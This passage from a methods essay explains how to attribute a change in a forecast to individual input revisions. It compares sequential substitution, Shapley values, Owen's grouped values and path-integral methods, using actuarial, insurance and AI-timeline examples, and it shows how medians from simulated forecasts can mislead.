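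An analyst who has already seen the results can nearly always find a plausible reason to choose the order that suits their story. Choosing the order before running the model is therefore safer, as is publishing the mixed runs so that readers can try other orders.

### How Social Security's actuaries explain a changed forecast

The US Social Security programme, which pays retirement and disability benefits, publishes one of the longest-running breakdowns of a changing forecast. Its main figure is the actuarial balance, which compares the programme's income and costs over 75 years as a percentage of the wages it taxes. In the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the Social Security Trustees report that the balance worsened from −3.82% to −4.42% in a year, and they divide the change among six categories. Chu and Burkhalter (2026), in *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance*,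 add up the same categories for every year since 1983.

| Category | Change in 2026 (percentage points) | Change since 1983 | Share of change since 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation and regulation | −0.16 | −0.26 | 6% |
| Valuation period | −0.07 | −2.51 | 56% |
| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.44 | −0.51 | 12% |
| Economic data and assumptions | +0.10 | −0.90 | 20% |
| Disability data and assumptions | +0.02 | −0.31 | 7% |
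| Methods and programme data | −0.05 | +0.05 | −1% |
| Total | −0.60 | −4.44 | 100% |

The valuation period is the 75-year window, which moves forward a year with each report. The Trustees define the effect of this move as the change that would have occurred if the law, data, assumptions and methods had all stayed the same, so it is a first step from the old forecast. They state no order for the other categories, and they mention interactions only within the methods category, where a leftover item of about −0.02 combines interactions with small updates. A reader who disagrees with the lower birth rate, to which the Trustees attribute −0.33, can't tell whether they measured its effect before or after that of the change in immigration.

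The ambiguity probably matters little for the Trustees' revisions, because they are small and, as Biewen points out, interactions shrink faster than the changes that cause them. The Trustees lowered the assumed birth rate from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. But the Takeoff Speeds update raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5× to 12× a year, which is too large a change to ignore the interactions.

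The attribution also depends on where the boundaries between categories fall. A 2025 law cut the income tax that people pay on their benefits, and the Trustees put its effect of −0.16 under legislation. New Treasury estimates implied a smaller fall in revenue from this tax than the law alone did, and the Trustees put the resulting +0.04 under methods and programme data. To find how much the outlook for this tax worsened the balance, a reader would have to add the two figures.

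Fixed categories make the yearly tables comparable, but adding up sequential credits over many editions can leave a nonzero total for an input that has returned to its original value. Suppose the forecasters in the invented model make all three revisions in the order D, c, a, and a year later withdraw them in the same order. The first edition credits D with −5 years. The second starts from 10 years, and restoring D takes the forecast to 13.33, a credit of +3.33. After all three withdrawals the forecast is back at 20 years, yet the running totals are −1.67 for D and +2.14 for a. Index-number theory, the branch of economics behind measures such as the consumer price index, has a requirement called time reversal, under which swapping the old and new periods should only flip the signs of the credits. De Boer (2006) notes in *Structural decomposition analysis and index number theory* that no single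 order meets this requirement.

### Profit and loss in insurance and finance

Insurers face a similar task. Under the European Union's Solvency 2 rules, an insurer that uses its own risk model must attribute each year's profit or loss to risk factors such as interest rates and exchange rates. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* (2022) describes sequential updating, the industry's name for sequential substitution, as common practice. The main disadvantage identified in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (2021) is that the results depend on the order of the updates.

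*Profit and loss attribution* (Flaig and Junike, 2023) uses market data from 2003 to 2022 to measure how much an attribution depends on the order. Its example is a ten-year US corporate bond owned by a European investor, whose value depends on interest rates, the extra yield investors demand for default risk, and the exchange rate. In 2022 the amount attributed to the exchange rate varied by 1.9 percentage points of the bond's face value across the six possible orders. With monthly steps, the average variation over all twenty years was smaller, at 0.2 to 0.4 points depending on the factor.

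Their other example shows how an order can hide an input's effect. A European investor buys the S&P 500 share index at 880 and sells forward 880 dollars to protect the original investment from a fall in the dollar. Over 2003 the index rises to 1,110 and the dollar falls from €0.95 to €0.79. If the analyst updates the exchange rate first, its credit is zero, because the hedge cancels its effect while the shares are still worth 880 dollars. If the analyst updates it last, its credit is a loss of €36.80, which is the fall in the dollar multiplied by the unhedged gain of 230 dollars. Flaig and Junike warn that an investor who saw only the zero might make the wrong decisions about hedging. They recommend averaging the results across orders.

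Actuaries have also tried smaller steps. Instead of updating each factor once a year, they update every factor a little each month or each day, always in the same order. In the invented model, if the analyst moves all three inputs halfway (D = 10.5, c = 0.45, a = 0.3) and then the rest of the way, the credit for algorithms ranges from 3.40 to 4.50 years depending on the order, compared with 2.86 to 5 years with full steps.

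This remedy suits markets better than forecasts. Exchange rates and interest rates follow a recorded path between two reporting dates, while a forecaster's inputs jump from one value to another when a new edition comes out. Moving all three inputs at the same pace is therefore also a convention, and a different path would give different credits. Even in finance, the order can still matter. *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations* reports a much simpler calculation for cases in which no two risk factors jump at the same moment, but three inputs revised in one edition jump together. *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (2021) reports that no unique breakdown exists when factors still interact after the steps have become infinitely small.

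### The spread across orders in economic accounts

Economists who use input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, have measured the spread more thoroughly than anyone else. Dietzenbacher and Los broke down the growth of labour costs in 214 Dutch sectors between 1986 and 1992 into four factors and calculated all 24 orders. In computer services, where labour costs rose by 128%, the results that de Boer reprints give these shares of the increase:

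| Factor | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost per unit of output | 7% | 16% |
| Technical change | 37% | 52% |
| Mix of final demand | 13% | 19% |
| Level of final demand | 21% | 38% |

The share for labour cost per unit is twice as large in one order as in another. The ranking of factors changes less, because the smallest share for technical change is almost as large as the largest share for any other factor. Forecasters could sometimes say, similarly, that one of their inputs contributed most in nearly every order, even when the size of its contribution is uncertain.

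In the invented model, an input is credited with the most change when it is replaced first, because the revisions overlap. Labour costs show the opposite effect. They are a product of factors that mostly grew, so a factor is credited with the most change when it is replaced last and multiplies a larger amount. An analyst can't tell which position favours an input without knowing how the model combines its inputs.

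In *Sense and sensitivity of structural decomposition analysis*, Jensen describes a similar experience with Danish data on energy use and carbon emissions. Choices analysts make before the calculation can affect the results and probably the conclusions.

When a model's result is a product of positive factors, index-number theory offers a way to avoid choosing an order. The logarithm of the result is a sum, and the factors' contributions to a sum don't interact. De Boer uses a method from Montgomery's work of 1929 and 1937, which splits the change in the result in proportion to the change in each factor's logarithm. The invented model multiplies the distance by the time per order of magnitude, and this method attributes 4.15 of the 10 years saved to the shorter distance and 5.85 to faster growth. For most Dutch sectors, de Boer's results came close to the average of the 24 orders.

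The method can't split the 5.85 years between compute and algorithms, because the model divides by the sum of their rates. It also doesn't apply to a model such as Takeoff Speeds, where the date isn't a simple product of the inputs because training compute has a ceiling and AI feeds back into research.

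## Averaging over every order with Shapley values

The credit that sequential substitution gives an input depends on the order, and an analyst often has no good reason to prefer one order. One solution is to average the credits over every order. In the invented model, where years to arrival equal D / (c + a), the cut in the distance D saves between 3.33 and 5 years depending on its place in the order, and the average over all six orders is 4.12. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for players in a game to divide what they earn by cooperating. When it is applied to a forecast, the input revisions are the players and the shift in the median is the earnings.

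### The formula and its weights

Suppose the forecasters revised n inputs. Let M(S) be the median when every input in the set S has its revised value and every other input keeps its old one. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [M(S + i) − M(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The difference in brackets is the shift in the median when the analyst revises i after the inputs in S. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and ! means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

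The shift at i's step depends only on which inputs came before it, not on their order, so many orders give the same shift. If S is the set of inputs before i, those inputs can be arranged in |S|! ways and the inputs after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Multiplying these and dividing by n! gives the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to measure how much each language model adds to a team, derives these weights the same way.

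For three inputs the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. This is the full calculation for D:

| Revised before D | Weight | Shift when D is revised | Weight × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 20 to 15 (−5.00) | −1.67 |
| c | 1/6 | 17.14 to 12.86 (−4.29) | −0.71 |
| a | 1/6 | 15 to 11.25 (−3.75) | −0.63 |
| c and a | 1/3 | 13.33 to 10 (−3.33) | −1.11 |
| Total | 1 | | −4.12 |

The same steps give −2.00 for compute growth c and −3.88 for algorithmic growth a, and the three credits sum to −10. Adding either D or a alone to the old model changes the median by 5 years, but D gets slightly more credit on average because its effect shrinks less when other revisions are already in place.

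The more inputs there are, the less the one-at-a-time changes affect an input's Shapley value. Each possible number of predecessors, from 0 to n − 1, has a combined weight of 1/n. With ten inputs, adding the revision to the old model gets a tenth of the weight, and undoing it in the new model gets another tenth. The other four fifths goes to comparisons where some, but not all, of the other revisions have already been made. For example, there are 126 possible sets of four predecessors, and each has a weight of 1/1,260.

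With two inputs, each input's Shapley value is the average of its effect when revised first and its effect when revised second. In the Takeoff Speeds update, faster growth of effective compute brings full automation forward by 5 years if revised first and 3 if revised second, so its Shapley value is about −4 years. The lower compute requirement brings it forward by 8 years if revised first and 6 if revised second, so its value is about −7. Growth therefore accounts for about 36% of the 11-year shift, less than the half that the update's author credited to it. The four dates are coarse, so each Shapley value could be off by half a year or more.

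### Each interaction is split equally

The separate items listed in the one-at-a-time analysis explain the averages. In any order of revisions, each item takes effect when the last input involved in it changes. The overlap between D and a, for example, has no effect until the analyst has revised both, so all of it is attributed to whichever is revised later. D comes later in half of all orders, so on average each input gets half of the overlap. When three inputs interact, each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the interaction. In general, the Shapley value divides an interaction among k inputs into k equal parts.

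For D this means taking its separate change, half of each pairwise interaction and a third of the three-way interaction:

−5.00 + 0.71/2 + 1.25/2 − 0.30/3 = −4.12

*A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) shows the same result with algebra. Its example outcome contains the term β₃X₂X₃, which vanishes if either variable is missing. Adding X₂ makes the term appear in two of the four combinations it can join, so X₂ gets half of the term and X₃ gets the other half.

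Splitting the interaction equally hides whether both revisions were needed to produce the change or either would have been enough. In the model with two routes to AI, both dates move from 2050 to 2030 and the earlier one counts. Either revision alone would bring arrival forward by 20 years, and each gets a credit of 10. If the milestone instead requires both routes to succeed, neither revision alone has any effect, yet each still gets 10. Reporting the interaction separately, as +20 years in the first model and −20 in the second, distinguishes the two cases.

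### Four axioms

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, state them for players in a game. In terms of a forecast they mean the following:

| Axiom | Meaning for a forecast |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The credits add up to the total shift in the median. |
| Symmetry | Two revisions that have the same effect in every combination with the others get the same credit. |
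| Null player | A revision that never moves the median, whatever else changes, gets zero. |
| Additivity | If the headline figure is the sum of two figures, the credits for the sum equal the credits for its parts added together. |

The other methods each fail one of these properties. Changing one input at a time violates efficiency because the individual effects don't sum to the total change. Applying the revisions in any fixed order violates symmetry because two identical revisions that overlap get different credit depending on which comes first.

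Additivity can save work. The Takeoff Speeds update's headline date of about 2030 is the average of the dates from three scenarios, so an analyst with the mixed runs for each scenario could calculate the credits for each one and average them to get the exact credits for the headline date. This shortcut doesn't extend to adding up the stages of a simulated forecast, because the median of a sum of uncertain quantities is generally not the sum of their medians.

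Shapley values also satisfy time reversal, the requirement from index-number theory that no single order meets. If forecasters make all three revisions in the invented model and withdraw them all a year later, D gets −4.12 years and then +4.12, so its running total returns to zero. Running totals can still end up nonzero if the inputs return to their starting values by a different route. Suppose the forecasters cut D in one edition (−5 years for D), raise growth in the next (−5 years for growth) and then withdraw both revisions at once. The Shapley values for the withdrawal are +4.17 for D and +5.83 for growth, which leaves running totals of −0.83 for D and +0.83 for growth.

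### The credits depend on how inputs are grouped

The analyst has to decide what counts as one input before averaging. If c and a are merged into a single growth input, there are only two orders. D saves 5 years if it goes first and 3.33 if it goes second, so its credit is −4.17 instead of −4.12. The credit changes because D gets a third of the three-way interaction of −0.30 when there are three inputs, but half of it when there are two. Pairwise interactions don't cause this problem, because D gets half of its interactions with c and a whether or not they are merged.

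The effect is small here because the three-way interaction is small, but it can be large. In the two-route model, suppose the first route depends on one revision and the second on two revisions that have no effect without each other. If the second route's two revisions are merged, each route gets 10 years of credit. Listing them separately doesn't change the forecast, but they now complete their route before the first route's revision takes effect in only two of the six orders. The first route's credit therefore rises to 13.33 years, and the other two revisions get 3.33 each.

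This problem affects the Takeoff Speeds update, whose growth revision changed nine settings at once. An analyst could treat them as one input, as two (hardware and software) or as nine, and the credit for the lower compute requirement might depend on that choice.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen offered a remedy in 1977 by extending the Shapley value to players who form unions. The analyst first divides the shift among groups and then divides each group's credit among its members. This is the same as averaging only over orders that keep each group's members next to each other. With c and a in one group, four of the six orders qualify, and they give −4.17 for D, −1.98 for c and −3.85 for a. The credits for c and a sum to −5.83, which is what the merged growth input would get. Groups can also contain smaller groups. *Inequality decomposition values*, which divides income inequality among sources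 of income such as wages, finds Owen's value a useful alternative to the plain Shapley value.

Nesting makes the credits consistent between the summary and the detail, but the analyst still has to choose the groups. Compute spending, for instance, could belong with hardware efficiency under "compute" or with the number of researchers under "investment". As with the order in a waterfall chart, it is safer to fix the groups before seeing results and to keep them in the next edition.

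### The cost in runs, and sampling orders

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the forecast with every combination of old and new inputs, so ten revised inputs take 1,024 runs and twenty take more than a million. The same runs give the Shapley value of every input.

Grouping inputs reduces the number of runs, as Audoly and colleagues point out. If the analyst puts ten inputs into two groups of three and two groups of two, the group credits need 16 runs. Dividing each group's credit among its inputs with Owen's method takes another 128, since only one group at a time has a mixture of old and new values. The total is 144 runs, about a seventh of the 1,024 needed without grouping.

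The analyst can also sample orders at random, a standard shortcut for large problems. *Who's responsible?* (2019), which divides the credit for a model's performance between its training data and its learning algorithm, cites a line of research on such sampling methods. With 20 inputs, 100 random orders need at most 1,902 runs. The credits in every order sum exactly to the total shift, so the sampled credits do too, and the analyst can't use the sum to check for sampling error. The analyst has to estimate that error from how much an input's credit varies between orders. In the invented model, the credit for algorithms has a standard deviation of 0.88 years across the six orders, so an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.09 years, or a month.

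Pairing each order with its reverse is more efficient. An input that comes before another in one order comes after it in the other, so the pair splits every pairwise interaction equally between the two inputs, and only interactions among three or more inputs cause error. In the invented model, the order D, c, a and its reverse give credits of −4.17, −1.90 and −3.93 years, all within 0.1 years of the exact values. For ten inputs, a single pair takes 20 runs, fewer than the 22 needed to add and undo every revision one at a time, and its credits sum to the total change. If a second pair gives similar credits, the interactions among three or more inputs are probably small. When the model is a simulation, each additional run also has its own random noise.

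### Moving all inputs together in small steps

Shapley values average over orders in which inputs jump from old to new one after another. A different approach is to move all the inputs at once, a little at a time, and credit each with its share of every small shift. Economists know this as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, explain that integrated gradients, a technique for explaining the predictions of neural networks, applies the same idea. An input's credit is the change in its value multiplied by the median's average sensitivity to it along the path:

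creditᵢ = (new value − old value) × average of ∂M/∂xᵢ along the path

In the invented model, let g be total growth, c + a. Each order of magnitude of D adds 1/g years to the date. As g rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.9, the average of 1/g is ln(1.5)/0.3, or 1.35. D falls by 3, so its credit is −4.05 years, and growth gets the remaining −5.95. The date is equally sensitive to c and a at every point, so they share growth's credit in proportion to their increases of 0.1 and 0.2, which gives −1.98 and −3.96. These credits don't change if the analyst merges c and a, which is an advantage over Shapley values.

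The method replaces the choice of order with a choice of path, because the inputs need not move at a steady pace. One analyst could raise growth by the same percentage at each step, which is a straight path in its logarithm. Another could describe the same revision as a fall in the time each order of magnitude takes, from 1.67 years to 1.11, and reduce that time by the same amount at each step.

| Method, with c and a merged | Credit to D | Credit to growth |
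|---|---|---|
| Steady steps in D and in growth | −4.05 | −5.95 |
| Steady steps in D and in the logarithm of growth | −4.11 | −5.89 |
| Steady steps in the logarithms of both | −4.15 | −5.85 |
| Steady steps in D and in time per order of magnitude | −4.17 | −5.83 |
| Shapley value | −4.17 | −5.83 |

The third row uses Montgomery's index-number method, which de Boer applied to the Dutch sectors. All the rows agree to within about six weeks, whereas D's credit ranges from 3.33 to 5 years depending on the order. The rows would differ more for a larger revision. They differ because converting a growth rate to a doubling time isn't a linear rescaling, unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The path integral's credits change under the first conversion but not the second. Shapley values use only the old and new values of each input, so they don't depend on the units.

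When an input is a distribution, the analyst must also choose what "halfway" between the old and new versions means. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress went from 0.21–0.65 to 0.244–0.775 orders of magnitude a year. Halfway could mean a distribution with an 80% range of about 0.23–0.71, or it could mean drawing from the old distribution in half of the runs and from the new one in the other half. The median may respond differently to the two.

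Some revisions, such as adding the feedback from AI to research, have no halfway point. A half-strength version would be a third model that nobody proposed. Integrated gradients also require a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that this rules out tree ensembles, which split their inputs at thresholds. Some timeline models have similar jumps. Each run of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model gives its date in whole years, so a small change in an input often leaves a run's date unchanged.

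In the two-route model, sharp corners can badly distort the result. Suppose one route's date moves from 2050 to 2030 and the other's from 2050 to 2031. Along a steady path, the first route's date is always slightly earlier, so that route gets credit for all 20 years and the other gets none. The Shapley values are 10.5 and 9.5 years, which credit the two nearly identical revisions more reasonably.

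### Shapley effects divide up variance

Forecasters can also use the Shapley value to compute the confusingly named Shapley effects, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. The statisticians Art Owen and Clémentine Prieur developed them in 2017 for inputs that depend on one another. Like tornado diagrams and Sobol' indices, Shapley effects show which uncertainties matter within a single forecast.

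Suppose a date is the sum of two independent quantities with standard deviations of 8 and 2 years. Their Shapley effects are 94% and 6% of the variance. If the forecasters leave the wide quantity unchanged and lower the centre of the narrow one by 5 years, the narrow one accounts for the entire shift. Like Sobol' indices, Shapley effects can't show which way an input moved the forecast. A report that gives an input's "Shapley contribution" should state whether it is a share of the shift between two editions or of the variance in one of them.

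### Uses outside timeline forecasting

Budhathoki and colleagues solved a problem very similar to explaining a revised forecast. They wanted to know why the distribution of a quantity, such as a retailer's stock levels, had changed from one week to the next. They describe the system as a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others, and replace each variable's old relationship to its direct causes with the new one. The credit for each replacement is its Shapley value. Their definition covers a change in any summary of the distribution, including the median.

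In a test on 1994 US census data, the method was used to explain why a larger share of men than of women earned more than $50,000. It gave nearly all the credit to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. Differences in education, and in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation, got credit close to zero. The method requires a correct causal graph, and random variation between samples can give credit to relationships that didn't change. Timeline models largely avoid both problems because the forecasters wrote the model themselves and know which inputs they revised.

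Later work has kept the approach while changing what it measures and how much computation it needs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a drop in a machine-learning model's performance among the changes in its data, and proves that none of the drop is attributed to data that didn't change. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) offers Shapley values alongside a single causal order, in which the analyst replaces causes before their effects. With nine variables plus an outcome to explain, the causal order would need 9 estimates and Shapley values would need 1,024. In 2026, *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* still describes the Budhathoki method as a way to avoid dependence on order, and *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions* applies it to differences in means, which are easier to handle than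 medians, to find what separates a system's current state from a desired one.

Researchers have also used Shapley values to divide AI progress itself between compute and algorithms, two of the main inputs to timeline models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) did so because its model of performance was nonlinear, so simple ratios of coefficients wouldn't work. Among the pairs of well-known image classifiers it compared, the share of improvement credited to algorithms ranged from 70% for the step from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 down to 25% for the later step from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, as compute became more important.

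*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a lower share for algorithms in text. It analysed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and credited 5–40% of the gains to algorithms and 60–95% to scaling compute. It also found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months, but developers increased compute even faster. The range is wide because algorithmic gains are hard to measure. For example, the paper's estimate of the Transformer's advantage runs from 3× to 46×.

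Later evidence suggests that part of this joint gain is an interaction. Epoch AI's comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM implies that some algorithmic gains exist only at scale, and splitting those gains equally is a convention. The study also covers only pre-training and ends before developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. *From AGI to ASI* gives growth rates by which compute supplies about 60% of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and algorithms supply 40%. That split needs no Shapley values because the two rates add.

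### Arguments for and against

The case for Shapley values is strongest when a reader wants one number per input and the inputs interact. The credits sum to the total change and don't depend on anyone's choice of order. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used the Shapley value as the basis of a unified framework for breaking down statistics such as inequality measures. Audoly and colleagues consider the method underused in economics, where nearly every model has interactions, and list recent papers that use it to explain gaps in wealth and the take-up of disability insurance.

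Sundararajan and Najmi object that the proof of uniqueness is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers who explain machine-learning models use many different Shapley values because they disagree about what it means for an input to be absent. One common version averages over the training data that match the known inputs. On a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, this version still gave credit to all seven. The problem mostly disappears for a revised forecast, where an absent revision clearly means that the input keeps its old value. Sundararajan and Najmi call the version that uses old values Baseline Shapley, and in their diabetes test it gave the unused inputs no credit. The analyst must still choose how to group the revisions.

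The mixed runs are a more serious problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with inputs X₁, X₂ and their product X₃. Changing X₁ alone produces a combination that can't occur, and we learn little about anything real from the model's output there. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly argues that some sets of inputs should not count at all when explaining a model. The Takeoff Speeds run with only the lower requirement has this flaw because it mixes fast and slow algorithmic progress, and the Shapley value gives it as much weight as the run with only faster growth.

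An analyst can drop the orders that pass through such runs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) develops this idea by averaging only over orders that respect what is known about cause and effect. In the Takeoff Speeds update, this leaves one order, growth first, and changes the credits from −4 and −7 to −5 and −6. Kumar and colleagues consider the answer's strong sensitivity to prior knowledge a weakness. For forecasts, it seems more like a reason to state that knowledge openly, because the forecasters know which of their new values they derived from others.

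Kumar and colleagues also criticise equal splitting. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same credit, however large its value. The same happens in a timeline model where AI arrives at the later of two dates. If one date moves from 2050 to 2030 and the other from 2050 to 2020, arrival moves to 2030 and each revision gets 10 years of credit, even though the second revision was larger. Efficiency and symmetry force this result, because neither revision changes the arrival date without the other. Additivity then extends the equal split to the interactions in every other model. The game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called additivity "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the null-player condition.

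Another method scales the separate changes until they sum to the total, so that larger revisions absorb more of the overlap, but it fails when revisions pull in opposite directions. In the invented model with c and a merged, where both revisions shorten the forecast, it gives −4.29 for D and −5.71 for growth, close to the Shapley values. If the forecasters instead raise D from 12 to 15, the separate changes are +5 and −6.67 years, which sum to half of the actual shift of −3.33. Doubling them to match would credit D with a 10-year delay and growth with a 13.33-year gain, which no order of substitution produces. The Shapley values are +4.17 and −7.50, which are averages of shifts in the model. Even the Shapley values shouldn't appear as percentages, since growth would get 225% of the shift.

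The hardest objection to answer is that people will misread the numbers. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood the charts from a popular Shapley tool and trusted them too much. They also doubt that an average over every possible comparison is a sensible explanation, since people usually want one particular comparison. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input irrelevant to a prediction can still get credit. Something similar happens in the two-route model, where each revision gets 10 years although withdrawing either one alone would leave the forecast at 2030.

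In the invented forecast, undoing only the revision to D gives a median of 13.33 years, but a reader who rejects that revision might add its credit of 4.12 years back to the new date and get 14.12. Publishing the results of all eight runs next to the credits lets that reader look up the right date, and it takes no extra runs because the analyst already needs all eight to calculate the credits.

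## Why medians are harder to break down than they look

In the invented model, a single date could stand in for the median, but most published forecasts are simulations. All three methods still work on them, because the analyst can rerun the simulation for each mix of old and new inputs and compare the medians. However, a median depends only on where the middle run falls, so it can stay the same when much of the forecast changes, or move a lot when very little does.

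### Median inputs or the median of many runs

When the invented model's inputs are uncertain, running it with the median inputs no longer gives the simulated median. Years to arrival are D / g, where g is total growth. Suppose D is equally likely to be 9, 12 or 18 orders of magnitude, and g is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.75 a year. If the two are independent, the nine equally likely results are 12, 15, 16, 20, 24, 30, 30, 40 and 60 years. The simulated median is the fifth result, 24 years, while the median inputs, D = 12 and g = 0.6, give 20 years.

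The forecasters then cut every possible value of D by a quarter and raise the fastest growth rate from 0.75 to 0.9.

| Inputs revised | Median-input run | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 24 |
| D | 15 | 18 |
| g | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

In the median-input run, the whole 5-year shift is attributed to D, because the middle growth rate is still 0.6. The simulated median falls by 9 years, with Shapley values of −5.5 for D and −3.5 for growth. Growth contributes here because the run in the middle of the old distribution combined the longest distance with the fastest growth (18 / 0.75 = 24). Both columns end at 15 years, so you can't tell from the new forecast alone that the breakdowns differ.

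Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model has a similar gap between its median of about 2043 and the single run's date of 2040. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the model's website summarises simulations from 10,000 sampled sets of inputs. That summary, *Monte Carlo analysis*, uses the same compute requirement as the single run, so the three-year gap probably comes from the spread of the inputs rather than different settings. If so, a change in the simulated median might divide among the input revisions differently from a change in the single-run date.

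Subtracting one median from another is also unreliable. In the same summary, the median date by which AI can automate 20% of economic tasks is 2038.3, and the median date for all tasks is 2043.3, five years later. But the median time between the two milestones is only 2.9 years, because the run with the median start isn't the run with the median finish. To find how long a stage takes, an analyst has to measure it within each run.

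Some inputs, such as the shape of a trend, have no natural median. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models extrapolates the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Each run of the model randomly picks a shape for the trend. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the last) and 10% to subexponential growth (each takes 10% more).

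A median-input run has to use one growth shape. In this model, it gives January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, while Lifland's simulated median was August 2027. AI Futures Project compared this model with its newer one, whose median-input run gives December 2031. It measured the gap of about five years from the superexponential run because the newer model's median inputs also produce superexponential growth, which makes the comparison closer. But if the old model's shapes are sorted from slowest to fastest, the median shape is exponential, and starting from that run would have made the gap 20 months shorter.

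AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that made a worse error by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median-input date in the new one. In Lifland's time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026, more than half a year before the simulated median, so part of the apparent shift would exist even if no input had changed.

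An analyst can avoid the problem by fixing one input at a chosen value, drawing all the others at random and taking the median of the results. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, did this for a model with eight parameters in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One parameter, which ranges from 0.3 to 1, sets how fast software gains become harder to find. Fixing it at 0.9 moved the median from mid-2032 to 2034.

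### Widening a range can move the median

Forecasters sometimes become less sure of an input without changing their central estimate. If that input is the only uncertain one, the median usually doesn't move. With D fixed at 12, growth rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give 40, 20 and 13.3 years. The middle growth rate always gives the middle date, so the median is 20, the same as if growth were certain to be 0.6.

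That changes when a second input is uncertain. Suppose D has a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of 12 and an 80% range of about 6 to 23. If growth is fixed at 0.6, the simulated median is still 20 years. If growth is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, the median is about 21.6. Halving growth doubles the time, while raising it by half cuts the time by only a third, so the slow runs delay the median more than the fast runs bring it forward.

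Whether a wider range keeps the same centre also depends on the scale. If the forecasters had widened growth to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, a factor of 1.5 in each direction, the median would have stayed at exactly 20.

Lifland's May 2025 update made two changes to the share of AI progress that comes from software, which the earlier version had fixed at 50%. It raised the share to 55% and, as a separate item, made it uncertain. In the time-horizon model, the higher share moved the median one month earlier, and the added uncertainty moved it three months later. Lifland warns that these effects aren't precise to within one or two months, so the difference is only just visible. Listing them separately was still the right choice, because a single entry for "software share" would have shown a delay of about two months, and readers might have concluded that faster software progress makes superhuman coders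 arrive later.

### Revisions that leave the middle alone

A revision can greatly change the chance of early arrival without moving the median. In December 2025, Kokotajlo adjusted the output of the AI Futures Model to reflect his overall judgement. He kept the median and moved probability towards both ends, giving a 9% chance of AGI (AI that can do almost everything) by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Every method for dividing a median shift gives this adjustment zero credit because the median did not move.

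More often, a set of revisions moves all parts of the distribution by different amounts. These are the changes that Lifland's May 2025 revisions made to his time-horizon model:

| Percentile | April 2025 | May 2025 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 months |
| 50th | August 2027 | February 2029 | 18 months |
| 90th | 2039 | 2052 | 13 years |

Someone preparing for an early arrival cares mostly about the 10th percentile, in the top row. The credits for the 18-month shift in the median don't apply there, since a revision that slows the typical run might hardly affect the runs that were already fast. An analyst can break down the 10th percentile from the same mixed runs, without doing any new ones.

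### A small change in the mixture and a large jump

The median is least stable when a forecast mixes fast and slow runs with few arrival dates between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 48% of runs are fast and arrive evenly over 2028–2030, while the other 52% are slow and arrive evenly over 2035–2055. The median then falls among the slow runs. Reaching 50% takes 2 of their 52 percentage points, which is 2/52 of their 20-year range, or about 0.8 years, so the median is about 2035.8.

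If the share of fast runs rises to 52%, the median lies among the fast runs, 50/52 of the way through their two-year range, at 2029.9. Changing the type of four runs in every hundred has moved the median almost six years earlier, while the chance of arrival by 2030 has risen only from 48% to 52%.

Now suppose three revisions caused the increase. A and B each raised the fast share by 1.5 points, and C raised it by 1 point.

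| Revision | Added to the old model (years) | Undone in the new model (years) | Shapley value (years) | Chance of arrival by 2030 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.57 | +0.06 | −1.98 | +1.5 |
| B | −0.57 | +0.06 | −1.98 | +1.5 |
| C | −0.38 | +0.04 | −1.88 | +1.0 |
| Sum (before rounding) | −1.52 | +0.15 | −5.85 | +4.0 |

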